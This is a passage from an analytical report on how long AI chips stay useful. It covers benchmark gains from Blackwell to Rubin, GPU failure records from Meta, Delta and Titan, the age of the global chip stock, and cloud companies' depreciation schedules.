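Benchmarks that run whole models avoid some of these problems. The best known is MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons. It measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality, and has separate tests for inference. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that in June 2026, GB300s trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200s. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was first included in the training tests in November, and NVIDIA (2026) reported up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra.

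Larger numbers of old chips can make up for such a gap. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026) reported a run on 1,024 Rubin chips. In June, NVIDIA had finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 2.02 minutes with 8,192 older GB200s. The GB200s took about half the time but used nearly four times as many chip-minutes. Part of that difference must arise because it is hard to keep so many chips busy during such a short job.

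Inference results vary much more, mainly because they depend on how quickly each user gets an answer. An operator can use the same chips to serve many users slowly or a few users fast, and old hardware falls furthest behind at high speeds. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that measures this trade-off. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) used it in *InferenceX v2* to compare Hopper with Blackwell. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) did the same for Rubin in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, using data from the cloud company CoreWeave that they had not verified. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives the company's own results for agentic coding, in which a model works through long programming sessions and uses other software.

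| Older and newer chip | Test | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200 | DeepSeek R1 at 75 tokens a second per user | Up to 55 times | Patel and colleagues |
| H200 to GB300 | Agentic coding | Up to 15 times per megawatt | NVIDIA |
| GB300 to Rubin | MLPerf inference | Up to 3.7 times | NVIDIA |
| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek R1 at up to 100 tokens a second per user | About 2 times per megawatt | Ibarra and colleagues |
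| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek R1 at 200 tokens a second per user | About 4 times per megawatt | Ibarra and colleagues |
| GB300 to Rubin | Agentic coding | Up to 30 times per megawatt | NVIDIA |

Rubin produces from 2 to 30 times as much per megawatt as the GB300. The largest figures tend to come from conditions that the older system can barely handle. At 300 tokens a second per user, for example, Rubin produces 5.4 times as much per megawatt, but that is the highest speed the GB300 can reach, according to Ibarra and colleagues. The baseline matters too. CoreWeave advertised a tenfold gain per megawatt over the GB200, but compared Rubin with a GB200 running software from 2025.

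Agentic work seems to favour Rubin strongly, and not only in NVIDIA's own tests. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported a more than tenfold gain per watt in an MLPerf test of agentic work. Long sessions use a lot of memory, and Rubin has more memory and higher bandwidth.

The gains are smaller per dollar. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour in total, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. Rubin's tokens cost about a third less than the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about two-thirds less at 200 to 250. NVIDIA promises that Rubin's tokens will cost a tenth as much as the GB200's for demanding agentic work.

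Newer hardware isn't always cheaper to use. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares systems at 200 tokens a second per user. The B300 costs 12% more per token than the older B200 for short sessions with the model Qwen3.5, but 33% less for long agentic sessions. Old chips are therefore likely to be replaced first for fast, interactive work and to stay in use much longer for slower jobs, such as processing documents overnight.

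### Where the gains came from

Smaller transistors have traditionally driven progress in chips, but they contributed very little to Blackwell's improvement over the H100, because TSMC makes both on variants of the same process. Smaller transistors still save power and space, but wafers have become so expensive that the step from 7 to 5 nanometres did not make circuitry cheaper in the cost model from the last section.

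Larger chips were more important. The machines that print circuits can expose only a limited area at a time, and NVIDIA's designs had reached that limit, so for Blackwell the company joined two pieces of silicon (dies) in one package. Designers can add more dies, side by side or stacked, as long as they can cool them. But a package with twice the silicon costs more to make, so this approach raises speed per chip much more than speed per dollar.

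Of the ways to make chips faster, lowering precision is the closest to running out. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed a thousandfold improvement in AI computing between 2016 and 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues show that he was comparing 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit operations on a Blackwell chip. Halving the bit width twice accounts for a factor of four. The Blackwell figure also includes a doubling from sparsity, a shortcut that works if half the numbers are zero. Without these two effects, the improvement is about 130-fold, or 84% a year instead of 138%.

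A 4-bit format can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1, and models lose accuracy as the numbers get coarser. Rubin can already store each weight as a 3-bit code that points to one of eight values in a shared table, but it then does the multiplication in 8 bits. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this would shrink the Chinese model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090. The weights would then fit on four Rubin chips instead of six. The method reduces memory use and data movement, but not computation.

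Memory itself has more room to improve, though its price is an obstacle. Rubin has 2.8 times the bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra because it uses HBM4, a new generation of stacked memory. At the long-run trend of 23% a year, that gain would take about five years.

Better links between chips have become one of the largest sources of gains in inference. The B200 and GB200 use the same generation of GPU, but the B200 comes in servers of eight, while a GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs with very fast links. Large mixture-of-experts models run better when operators spread them over many chips. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in the rack had almost three times the output of a B200. At 130 tokens a second the advantage nearly vanished, because each batch of work was small enough to fit on eight GPUs. Rack-scale links can keep improving, but they help only with work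 that needs many chips at once. An owner can't add them to an old server, so a developer cut off from new hardware misses this gain.

Much of the improvement in energy efficiency comes from these other changes. The 16-bit speed per watt of each year's fastest GPU grew by 55% a year, while power draw rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. At 1,100 watts, Blackwell Ultra uses about 0.08 trillionths of a joule per 4-bit operation, roughly 27 million times the thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit of information. One operation erases many bits, so the real margin is smaller, but the limit is still far off.

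The nearer obstacle is voltage. A chip uses most of its energy to charge and discharge wires and transistors, and this energy falls with the square of the voltage. Designers lowered the voltage with each generation until the mid-2000s, when current leaking through the transistors kept them from going much lower. Most later savings have come from specialised circuits, numbers stored in fewer bits, and shorter distances for data to travel. Reducing the number of bits further would save little more.

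### Whether the pace can last

Rubin's price is the best recent evidence of a slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* reports Morgan Stanley's estimates that large cloud companies will pay about $7.8 million for a Rubin rack, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. (The purchase orders at nearly $5 million were small, and big customers get better prices.) Each Rubin GPU costs $55,000, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the increase in GPU cost at 57%. The cost of memory rose much faster, to about $2 million a rack, because the rack holds far more memory than its predecessors and each gigabyte costs more now that AI demand has outrun supply.

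A buyer thus pays 1.95 times as much for a rack that trains models at most twice as fast, so training performance per dollar has barely improved. For inference, the best MLPerf result is 3.7 times the GB300's, so performance per dollar is 1.9 times as high. SemiAnalysis's hourly costs rise by only half between the two chips, which implies a larger gain in training performance per dollar, of about 1.3 times. Training performance per watt has also improved little. Data Gravity puts a GB300 rack at 132 to 140 kilowatts and Rubin-class racks at around 250, so power has risen almost as much as speed.

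These prices come from a shortage, so they don't show that the engineering has stalled, and memory could become cheaper when manufacturers expand. But how well old chips compete depends on what buyers actually pay for new ones. If NVIDIA and the memory makers keep most of the benefit of a new generation through higher prices, the old generation stays competitive for longer, however much better the new chip performs. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* reports prices of up to $8.8 million. At that price, Rubin would be a worse buy for training than the GB300 on the figures above.

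Specialised chips are a good reason to expect further gains. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers two and a half times the GB300's speed per dollar. Much of that gap is probably NVIDIA's profit margin, since the TPU's price is close to what Google pays to have it made, so competition could lower the price of computing substantially without any technical advance. Google has recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Google kept pace with NVIDIA in the November training tests.

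NVIDIA's published plans also point to faster hardware. Rubin Ultra will double the number of GPU packages in a rack, and a later generation, Feynman, will stack silicon in layers. But faster hardware may not make computing cheaper. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* estimates that a Rubin Ultra rack could cost 2.7 times as much as a Rubin rack, for twice as many packages. The gains may also take time. Programmers can reuse much of their low-level Blackwell code on Rubin, but Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman to require extensive rewriting, as the move from Hopper to Blackwell did.

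AI could speed up chip design. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange circuits on several generations of TPU, and far more capable tools now exist. They might find designs that people would miss, especially in how chips, memory and links work together. But a finished design still takes months to manufacture, and better design tools don't directly relieve the shortage of memory and advanced wafers.

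A rate near 49% therefore looks reasonable for inference that benefits from large, fast racks. For training, the 36% at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval seems a safer assumption until memory prices fall or competition reduces NVIDIA's margins. Using 36% would lengthen the four-year life in the earlier example to a little over five years.

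## Fleet records of how long chips work and what they are used for

The lifespan of about five years estimated in the last section assumes that the chip keeps working. Records from large fleets don't support the often-repeated estimate that data-centre GPUs wear out within three years. If they wore out that fast, owners would lose most of them before obsolescence mattered.

### Interruptions and replacements

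The best-known failure record comes from Meta, which trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned. The other 419 came about once every three hours, and Meta traced 58.7% of them to GPUs. If each of those roughly 246 GPU problems had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing 10% of these GPUs a year.

But an interruption means only that training stopped. In a run like this, all the GPUs work on the same step and exchange results before any can continue, so a single fault can halt the other 16,383. Engineers then restart the job from its last saved state, and the faulty GPU may need only a reset. One bad machine can also stop a job repeatedly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a later paper from Meta, describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which seven servers caused 37 interruptions.

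Counts of replaced chips are rarer, but *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) gives them for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) had 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, and the operators replaced four chips, or 0.4% a year. Its 608 H100s had 1,821 errors in 146 days, and the operators replaced two, or 0.8% a year. Many of the errors came from faulty user programs, and a reset or reboot cleared most of the rest.

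These rates are rough because there were so few replacements. The true annual rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Delta's chips also run under easier conditions than Meta's. Their average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and liquid cooling kept their average temperatures at 40°C or below. Staff had already replaced some faulty hardware during testing, before the count began. A cluster that trains large models around the clock would probably lose more chips, but even ten times the A100 rate would be less than 4% a year.

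Newer chips may not be more durable. When a row of memory fails on an A100 or H100, the chip can substitute a spare row at the next reset. Delta's H100s have 2.4 times as much memory as its A100s but the same 512 spare rows, and each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often as each A100. The substitution failed eight times on the H100s and never on the A100s. Memory also became the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's later job, at 22.9%, while faulty computing circuits fell from first to fourth. But Cui and colleagues found the rest of the H100's hardware much more reliable than the A100's.

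### Titan's faulty cards

The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory provides a longer but less reassuring record. Titan had 18,688 NVIDIA K20X GPUs, one in each of its computers, or nodes. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that it had one failure a week at first, though its operators had expected one a day. Failures began to rise in July 2015, about two and a half years after Titan began operating. At the worst point, it was losing 12 nodes a day.

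Engineers eventually found a manufacturing fault on the card that held the GPU. The GPU chip itself was sound. Heat and age made the fault worse, so cards near the top of a cabinet failed sooner. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 cards. It could not replace the rest because NVIDIA had stopped making the K20X. After that, about one of the new cards failed each day, compared with about five of the 9,188 old cards that remained.

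| Chips | What the count includes | Yearly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's 16,384 H100s | Interruptions traced to GPUs | 10% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Delta's 448 A100s | Replaced chips | 0.4% | Cui and colleagues |
| Delta's 608 H100s | Replaced chips | 0.8% | Cui and colleagues |
| Titan's 9,500 new cards | Failures after the replacements | 4% | Zimmer and colleagues |
| Titan's 9,188 old cards | Failures after the replacements | 20% | Zimmer and colleagues |

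*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, assumes that the world's stock of computing power depreciates at a rate of 0.3 a year. This assumption is based on a finding that Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. At a constant failure rate of 0.3 a year, 45% of chips would fail within two years and 70% within four.

Titan's records don't fit that rate. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) identifies two main types of failure among Titan's GPUs, double-bit memory errors and "falling off the bus", which means the rest of the computer can no longer reach the GPU. *SSH-Net* (2026), which analyses a cleaned version of the records, counts 19,319 GPUs, of which only 22% ever failed in either way. The laboratory removed many cards before they could fail, so 22% is too low, but most of those cards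 had already worked for about four years. The 2.8-year average probably leaves out most of the cards that never failed.

A figure of 0.3 a year is therefore too high even for Titan, which had a serious defect. Titan is more useful as a warning that one design fault can affect half a fleet and may take years to appear. Oak Ridge kept Titan running because it could still find or order thousands of replacement cards. If production halted, an owner in the same position would have to keep using the faulty cards or take parts from other machines.

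### The one-to-three-year figure

In 2024 an anonymous investor who posts online as Tech Fund quoted an unnamed AI architect at Google. The architect reportedly said that data-centre GPUs last one to two years, or three at most, at the usual utilisation of 60 to 70%. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported the remark, and TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeated it. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, on a Princeton University blog, later cited the same remark as evidence that technical analyses "have converged" on one to three years.

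The chain leads back to one unidentified person. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the claim to Tech Fund's post and questioned whether it was plausible. In a statement that appears in GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, Google called the comments inaccurate and said they did not represent its experience. Google rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in denying that they break quickly.

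The fleet records are better evidence, and they contradict the figure of one to two years. If it were right, Delta's operators would have had to replace nearly all their A100s within the 895 days, but they replaced fewer than 1%. Delta's chips were somewhat less busy than the architect's, but that could hardly explain so large a difference. Even among Titan's defective cards, most lasted more than three years.

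Heavy use may also do less damage than the quotation suggests. An electrical engineer quoted by GIXtools argued that the harm comes from switching a chip on and off, because the temperature changes strain its connections. Cui and colleagues list repeated heating and cooling among the common reasons a GPU loses its connection to the host computer ("falls off the bus"). A chip that runs steadily at a high load goes through fewer such cycles.

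Kshirsagar also writes that a three-year-old chip can be economically obsolete while it still works, because Blackwell chips run models four to five times as fast as the H100. One to three years may be a fair guess at how soon some operators would like something better, but that is separate from how long the chips physically last.

### When owners retire working chips

Owners have kept chips for much longer than three years. Titan ran from 2012 until the summer of 2019. According to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019), it was still the world's twelfth-fastest supercomputer two months before it closed, and researchers were still getting good results from its seven-year-old components. ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU* lists Delta's GPU system as in production from September 2022 to August 2027, so it should last about as long as many companies now expect their servers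 to last. By then the A100 design will be seven years old.

Large cloud companies rent chips to anyone, so the date they withdraw a type of chip gives some idea of when customers stop wanting it. Microsoft withdrew its original machines with NVIDIA's K80 and P100 in September 2023, and set September 2025 as the end for those with the V100. NVIDIA had announced these chips in 2014, 2016 and 2017, so the designs were about nine, seven and eight years old by those dates. The individual chips were younger, since Microsoft bought them after their release. Withdrawal dates also don't show how many chips were busy in their last years.

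In a rare disclosure, Amin Vahdat, who oversees Google's AI infrastructure, said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilised. Computing was scarce at the time, so even poor chips would have been used, and the early TPUs are a tiny part of Google's computing power. But the old chips evidently still worked, and Google considered them worth the electricity to run.

Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, has an explicit policy of moving chips to easier work as they age. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that its GPUs do intensive computing for five to six years and are in use 85 to 94% of that time. The operators then move them to less demanding systems for several more years. The paper's estimate of carbon emissions spreads the impact of manufacturing over ten years,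 six of intensive use and four of lighter use.

The ten-year figure is partly a forecast, because the H100s in the study were added to Jean Zay only in 2024. A public laboratory may also keep equipment longer than a company, since it has a fixed budget and doesn't have to earn a profit on each chip. But the five to six years of heavy use reflect the centre's experience with earlier hardware, and are hard to reconcile with a three-year physical limit.

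### The last frontier model trained on a chip

Leading developers stop using a chip for their largest models well before it wears out. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if its training compute was among the ten largest when it was published. This definition gave 149 models, trained on 14 chip designs.

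Epoch AI excluded any chip design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, since it may well be used to train another. It chose seven months because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier runs on the same modern chip were shorter than that.

Five chip designs from the V100 onwards had dropped out of frontier training, after a median life of 3.9 years (range 2.3 to 4.5). Seven earlier designs had a median life of 2.6 years (range 0.6 to 3.7). Epoch AI puts more weight on the newer group because frontier training became an industrial activity around the time of the V100. The newer designs were each used to train an average of 9.3 frontier models, compared with 2.1 for the older ones.

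The median is based on only five chip designs, so one more could shift it noticeably. Epoch AI could not identify the hardware used to train 24 of 88 frontier models, but it worked out that only nine of these could affect the result. Using publication dates makes the chips' frontier lives look slightly longer, because developers often announce a model weeks or months after they finish training it. Leaving out designs still in use probably has the opposite effect, because chips with unusually long frontier lives are more likely to be among them.

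The 3.9 years are also counted from the release of the chip design, so a developer who bought a chip eighteen months after release would have had about two and a half years of frontier training from it. That is shorter than most estimates of economic life in the earlier sections, and much shorter than the physical lives above.

Chips are not necessarily too slow for the frontier after four years, because faster chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. At Sastry and colleagues' six-month doubling time, training compute rises more than 200-fold over 3.9 years. At Del Sozzo and colleagues' long-run rate for 16-bit arithmetic, a new NVIDIA chip would be less than seven times as fast as one from 3.9 years earlier. The remaining factor of more than thirty had to come mostly from using more chips and running them for longer.

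Old chips therefore drop out of frontier training mainly because there are too few of them in one place. Without new chips, a developer could have approached the same total by combining several old clusters, but this would have taken a lot of power and engineering work.

Old chip designs can still train smaller models. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis for all notable models, a much broader group, one design from the V100 onwards was still in use 6.5 years after its release. The median was only 2.1 years because the broader analysis includes chips that developers hardly used and soon abandoned.

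### The work that old chips move to

Reliability is one reason to move old chips to smaller jobs, because the more chips a job uses, the more often one of them will stop it. Meta's later paper reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight GPUs, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about once every 50 minutes, while a job on eight would run for more than a year on average before stopping. If ageing chips become less reliable, their owner can therefore lose a lot of time on a very large job but little on a small one.

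Oak Ridge did this with Titan's remaining old cards. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 nodes would run for 57 hours between failures if all its cards were new, and 11 hours if all were old. They changed the scheduling software so that large jobs tended to get the new cards, while small jobs and those that needed no GPU went to the old ones. In simulation, large jobs got 33% more hours on reliable GPUs.

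An old cluster can still train a useful model of modest size. Training Lucie 7B, a French open model with seven billion parameters, took about 575,000 H100-hours on Jean Zay. An A100 does about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so at equal efficiency Delta's 448 A100s could do the same work in five to six months. A model of that size is far from the frontier, but many companies and researchers don't need anything larger. Frontier developers also run many small experiments to decide how to train their next big model.

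Inference suits old chips even better in one respect, because a company that serves a model to the public runs many separate copies of it. If a chip fails, only the copy on that chip or its neighbours has to restart. The copies don't need to exchange results, so the company can run them in different buildings and on different generations of hardware.

The main obstacle is memory. Kimi K3's 1,490 gigabytes of weights would fill 38 of Delta's A100s but only 16 of its H100s, not counting the memory needed for users' text. With the model spread over that many old chips, much of the running time would go to moving data between servers. Old chips are therefore better suited to small and medium-sized models, and to the slower jobs on which they did well in the last section's benchmarks.

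Inference now matters more to AI progress than it used to. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents may work for hours on one task, so both use far more inference than a chatbot giving short replies. Much of the training of reasoning models is also a kind of inference. The model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts can run on different machines from the weight adjustments, so a developer could run some of them on older chips.

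Old chips also help frontier training indirectly. If a developer moves routine inference from ten thousand H100s to older chips, those H100s become available for training. A policy that counted only the chips in frontier training runs would miss this contribution. Its size depends on how much of the developer's computing power comes from old chips, and in recent years that share has been small.

### The size and age of the world stock

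In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. It based this on estimated sales, so the total included chips not yet installed in a data centre and some that had since failed. The total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate would reach the equivalent of about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026.

So fast a rate of growth makes for a very young stock. If no chips had retired, the mix at the start of 2026 would have been roughly as follows:

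| Age of chips | Share of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 70% | 10.5 million |
| One to two years | 21% | 3.2 million |
| Two to three years | 6% | 1.0 million |
| More than three years | 3% | 0.4 million |

The last row is the least certain because it applies the growth rate since 2022 to earlier years. Old chips make up a larger share of all chips than of total computing power. For example, if the average chip sold gets 1.5 times as fast each year, chips more than two years old would be about 21% of all chips but only 9% of the computing power. The 21% would matter to inspectors who had to find and count every chip.

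Nine per cent of the total is 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than 80 times the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3. The chips more than three years old would alone match about 25 such clusters. They belong to many owners in many places, and most lack the links needed to work together on one job, so nobody could simply switch them over to a frontier run. But they could still do a lot of inference or train many smaller models.

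The stock of old chips also grows as fast as the total stock. If the 3.3-fold growth continued through 2026, chips more than two years old would amount to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, three times as many as a year before. If production then stopped, every chip would be more than two years old within two years, but nearly all of today's computing power would remain unless the chips began to fail.

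Nobody can yet be sure that today's AI chips won't fail more often as they age. On Delta, Cui and colleagues saw early failures followed by a period with few, but they have not yet seen the rise in failures that comes when equipment wears out. Their H100 record covers only 146 days, and chips less than two years old provide about nine-tenths of the world's computing power. Titan's faulty cards had also caused few problems by that age.

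## Company accounts and depreciation schedules

Each time companies that own AI chips publish accounts, they have to estimate how many years their equipment will stay in use, before they can see how the chips age. A small change in the estimate can move reported profits by billions of dollars. These estimates are one of the few public signs of how long the largest owners expect their equipment to stay in use, but accountants designed them to measure profit rather than computing power.

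### How depreciation works

A company that buys a long-lasting machine does not count the whole price as a cost in the first year. It spreads the price over the years it expects to use the machine, and each year's portion is called depreciation. The large cloud companies generally use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year:

**Yearly depreciation = (purchase price − expected resale value) / useful life**

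If a company buys $10 billion of servers and expects them to have no resale value, its depreciation expense is about $3.3 billion a year over three years or $1.7 billion a year over six. The six-year schedule therefore raises yearly pre-tax profit by about $1.7 billion for the first three years and lowers it by the same amount for the next three. Total depreciation is $10 billion under either schedule, and the company has already paid that amount.

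If the company instead plans to sell the servers after three years for $5 billion, its yearly charge is $1.7 billion, the same as for six years with no resale value. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, points out that American and international rules define useful life as how long the reporting company expects to use an asset, not how long the hardware could work. A three-year life may just mean that the company plans to sell the servers early and someone else will then run them.

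When a company changes its estimate, it leaves past accounts unchanged and spreads the remaining book value (the price minus depreciation so far) over the remaining years. After three years on a five-year schedule, the $10 billion of servers have a book value of $4 billion and an annual depreciation charge of $2 billion. If the company lengthens the life to six years, the annual charge falls by a third, to $1.3 billion.

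### The schedules since 2020

According to theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation*, Amazon in January 2020 lengthened the period over which it depreciates servers, because it found that it could use them for more than three years. Other companies later did the same.

| Company | Changes in server life | Latest life |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 to 4 years (2020), 4 to 5 (2022), 5 to 6 (2024), 6 to 5 for some equipment (2025) | 5 to 6 years |
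| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years (2023) | 6 years |
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years (2023) | 6 years |
| Meta | 4 to 5 years until 2024, then 5.5 (2025) | 5.5 years |
| CoreWeave | – | 6 years |
| Lambda | – | 5 years |
| Nebius | – | 4 years |

Microsoft's accounts give only a range of two to six years for equipment, so the six-year figure in the table is theCUBE Research's interpretation. Oracle also lengthened the useful life it assumes for its servers, and Cooper says that useful lives generally rose from three or four years to five or six.

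Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* lists the effects that Amazon disclosed. The 2022 change, which Amazon attributed to better hardware, software and data-centre designs, cut that year's depreciation by $3.6 billion. The 2024 change cut depreciation by another $3.2 billion.

Only a year later, Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment back to five years. Amazon (2026) cited the "increased pace of technology development", especially in AI, and reported that the cut added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025, less than half of what the previous year's change had saved. Amazon also retired some equipment early. The newsletter Deep Quarry puts the resulting charge at $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Another newsletter, Behind the Balance Sheet, quotes Amazon giving the same reason for the early retirements as for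 the shorter useful life.

In the month Amazon's cut took effect, Meta (2025) raised the life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years and expected this to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Meta had $68 billion of these assets at the end of 2024, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Dividing that sum by 5.5 instead of 5 would reduce annual depreciation by only $1.2 billion. Much of the remaining reduction probably comes from the rule about remaining book value.

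Amazon and Meta changed the useful lives they assign to their equipment in opposite directions, but ended up with similar figures. They also use the equipment differently, since Amazon rents computing to customers who can leave for newer chips, while Meta runs its own services. The opposite changes therefore may not show, as critics claim, that managers choose whatever life suits them.

Amazon and Microsoft announced no further cut to the useful life of servers in their 2026 statements. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in his letter to shareholders that "chips, servers, and networking gear" have a useful life of five to six years, so the company applies that range to AI chips too. In July, Microsoft lengthened the useful life of its data centres and office buildings from 15 to 25 years, citing its operating history. This lowered its forecast of 2026 capital spending to about $175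 billion because of how accounting rules classify leases, but its investment plans had not changed.

CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius rent out mainly AI chips, so their schedules are better evidence about these chips than those of companies with millions of ordinary servers. They use similar hardware for similar work, yet their estimates of its useful life range from four to six years, so much of any schedule is evidently judgement. theCUBE Research expects the large cloud companies to settle on five years as AI chips become a bigger part of their equipment.

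### Burry's charge and the replies

In November 2025, Michael Burry argued that the economic life of AI hardware was two to three years, and estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) replies that American rules treat a longer useful life as a change in estimate, not as fraud or the correction of an error, as long as the company has evidence to support it.

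Burry's total already looks dated because spending has grown so quickly. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that AI capital spending will rise from $250 billion in 2024 to $650 billion in 2026. Microsoft reported that about two-thirds of its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 went on short-lived equipment, mainly CPUs and GPUs. If the same share applies across the industry, companies will buy about $430 billion of such equipment in 2026. Annual depreciation would be $72 billion over six years or $144 billion over three. If the equipment enters service in mid-2026 on average, the three-year schedule would add $180 billion of depreciation by the end of 2028, from one year's purchases alone. The true figure would be lower because some of the money buys CPUs, which age more slowly. This calculation shows how much the assumed lifespan affects company accounts, but it doesn't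 test whether Burry is right about three years.

Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years, based on how long they have seen chips stay in use. Citing the customers' schedules is circular, since Burry's complaint was that those schedules are too long. The customers' experience is better evidence, and it fits the records in the last section, which show Google still using TPUs that were seven and eight years old. But Nvidia has a financial interest in long estimates, because customers who expected only three years of use would pay less for its chips.

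CoreWeave has more to lose than the large cloud companies. Kshirsagar reports that it had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia GPUs, mostly H100s, so its profits depend heavily on how long one type of chip keeps earning revenue. Its six-year depreciation schedule contradicts Burry's view. The disagreement can't be settled yet because the H100 came out in 2022 and no owner has run one for six years.

*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Microsoft gave some support for this when reporting results in July, attributing part of its cloud growth to efficiency gains across its existing CPUs and GPUs. But software that speeds up old chips often speeds up new ones as well, in which case an old chip does more work without becoming more competitive.

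Kshirsagar, who works at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, sides with Burry. He puts the chips' true life at one to three years, although his evidence on wear came largely from the anonymous remark that the fleet records contradict. His more original argument is that long schedules distort competition. If Microsoft spends $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure and half of it goes on hardware that lasts three years, each year's hardware costs about $13 billion per year of use. On a six-year schedule, Microsoft would report only half of that. Kshirsagar thinks the difference helps Microsoft and its partner OpenAI charge low prices while they win customers who will later find it hard to leave.

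If spending stays constant, however, the advantage is temporary. The gap between the two schedules grows to $20 billion in the third year, as purchases from several years overlap, and disappears in the sixth, when annual depreciation is $40 billion under both. Kshirsagar accepts this, but believes that companies will have locked in their customers by then. A bigger problem is that Microsoft pays for the chips at the same time under either schedule, so a longer one can help it charge customers less only if investors take the reported profit at face value and supply capital more cheaply.

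### Overstated profits without a short life

Straight-line depreciation can overstate early profits even if the company has estimated a chip's life correctly, because the chip earns most of its income in its first years but the charges are the same every year. In the earlier example of a chip worth running for four years, the resale value had fallen to about 18% of the purchase price after two. The book value at that point would still be 50% of the purchase price on the correct four-year schedule, and 67% on a six-year schedule.

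Zeoli (2026) argues in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that the cloud companies' accounts overstate their current profits, but not because six years is too long a depreciation period. American rules allow a company to charge more depreciation in the early years if that better reflects how it uses up an asset. Cooper suspects a different flaw, that depreciation on new AI infrastructure starts out too low because American rules, unlike international ones, do not require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately.

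If Zeoli is right, Burry could be correct about profits but wrong about how long chips stay in use. The question about profits is at least as important to investors, but only how long chips stay in use matters to a government deciding whether it can ignore existing ones.

Companies do not have to write down their equipment just because market prices fall. As Rajgopal explains, the American test compares the equipment's book value with all the cash the company expects from using and eventually selling it, without discounting for interest. A $30,000 chip two years into a six-year schedule has a book value of $20,000. Even if second-hand buyers would pay only $10,000, its owner does not have to write it down if it expects the chip to bring in $6,000 a year after running costs for the remaining four years. The test also usually covers groups of assets, so busy chips can make up for idle ones.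 A lack of write-downs is therefore poor evidence that old chips have kept their market value, though it is somewhat better evidence that their owners expect to keep using them.

### How much weight a schedule can bear

The managers who set these useful lives know more about their equipment than any outsider, and auditors review their reasoning. Cooper adds that if an estimate is too long, the company eventually has to raise its depreciation charges or report a loss when it retires equipment early, and managers have to explain either one to investors. Amazon did both within a few months. If the typical chip became useless after two or three years, more companies should have made similar corrections by now, and Amazon should have cut its estimate to less than five years.

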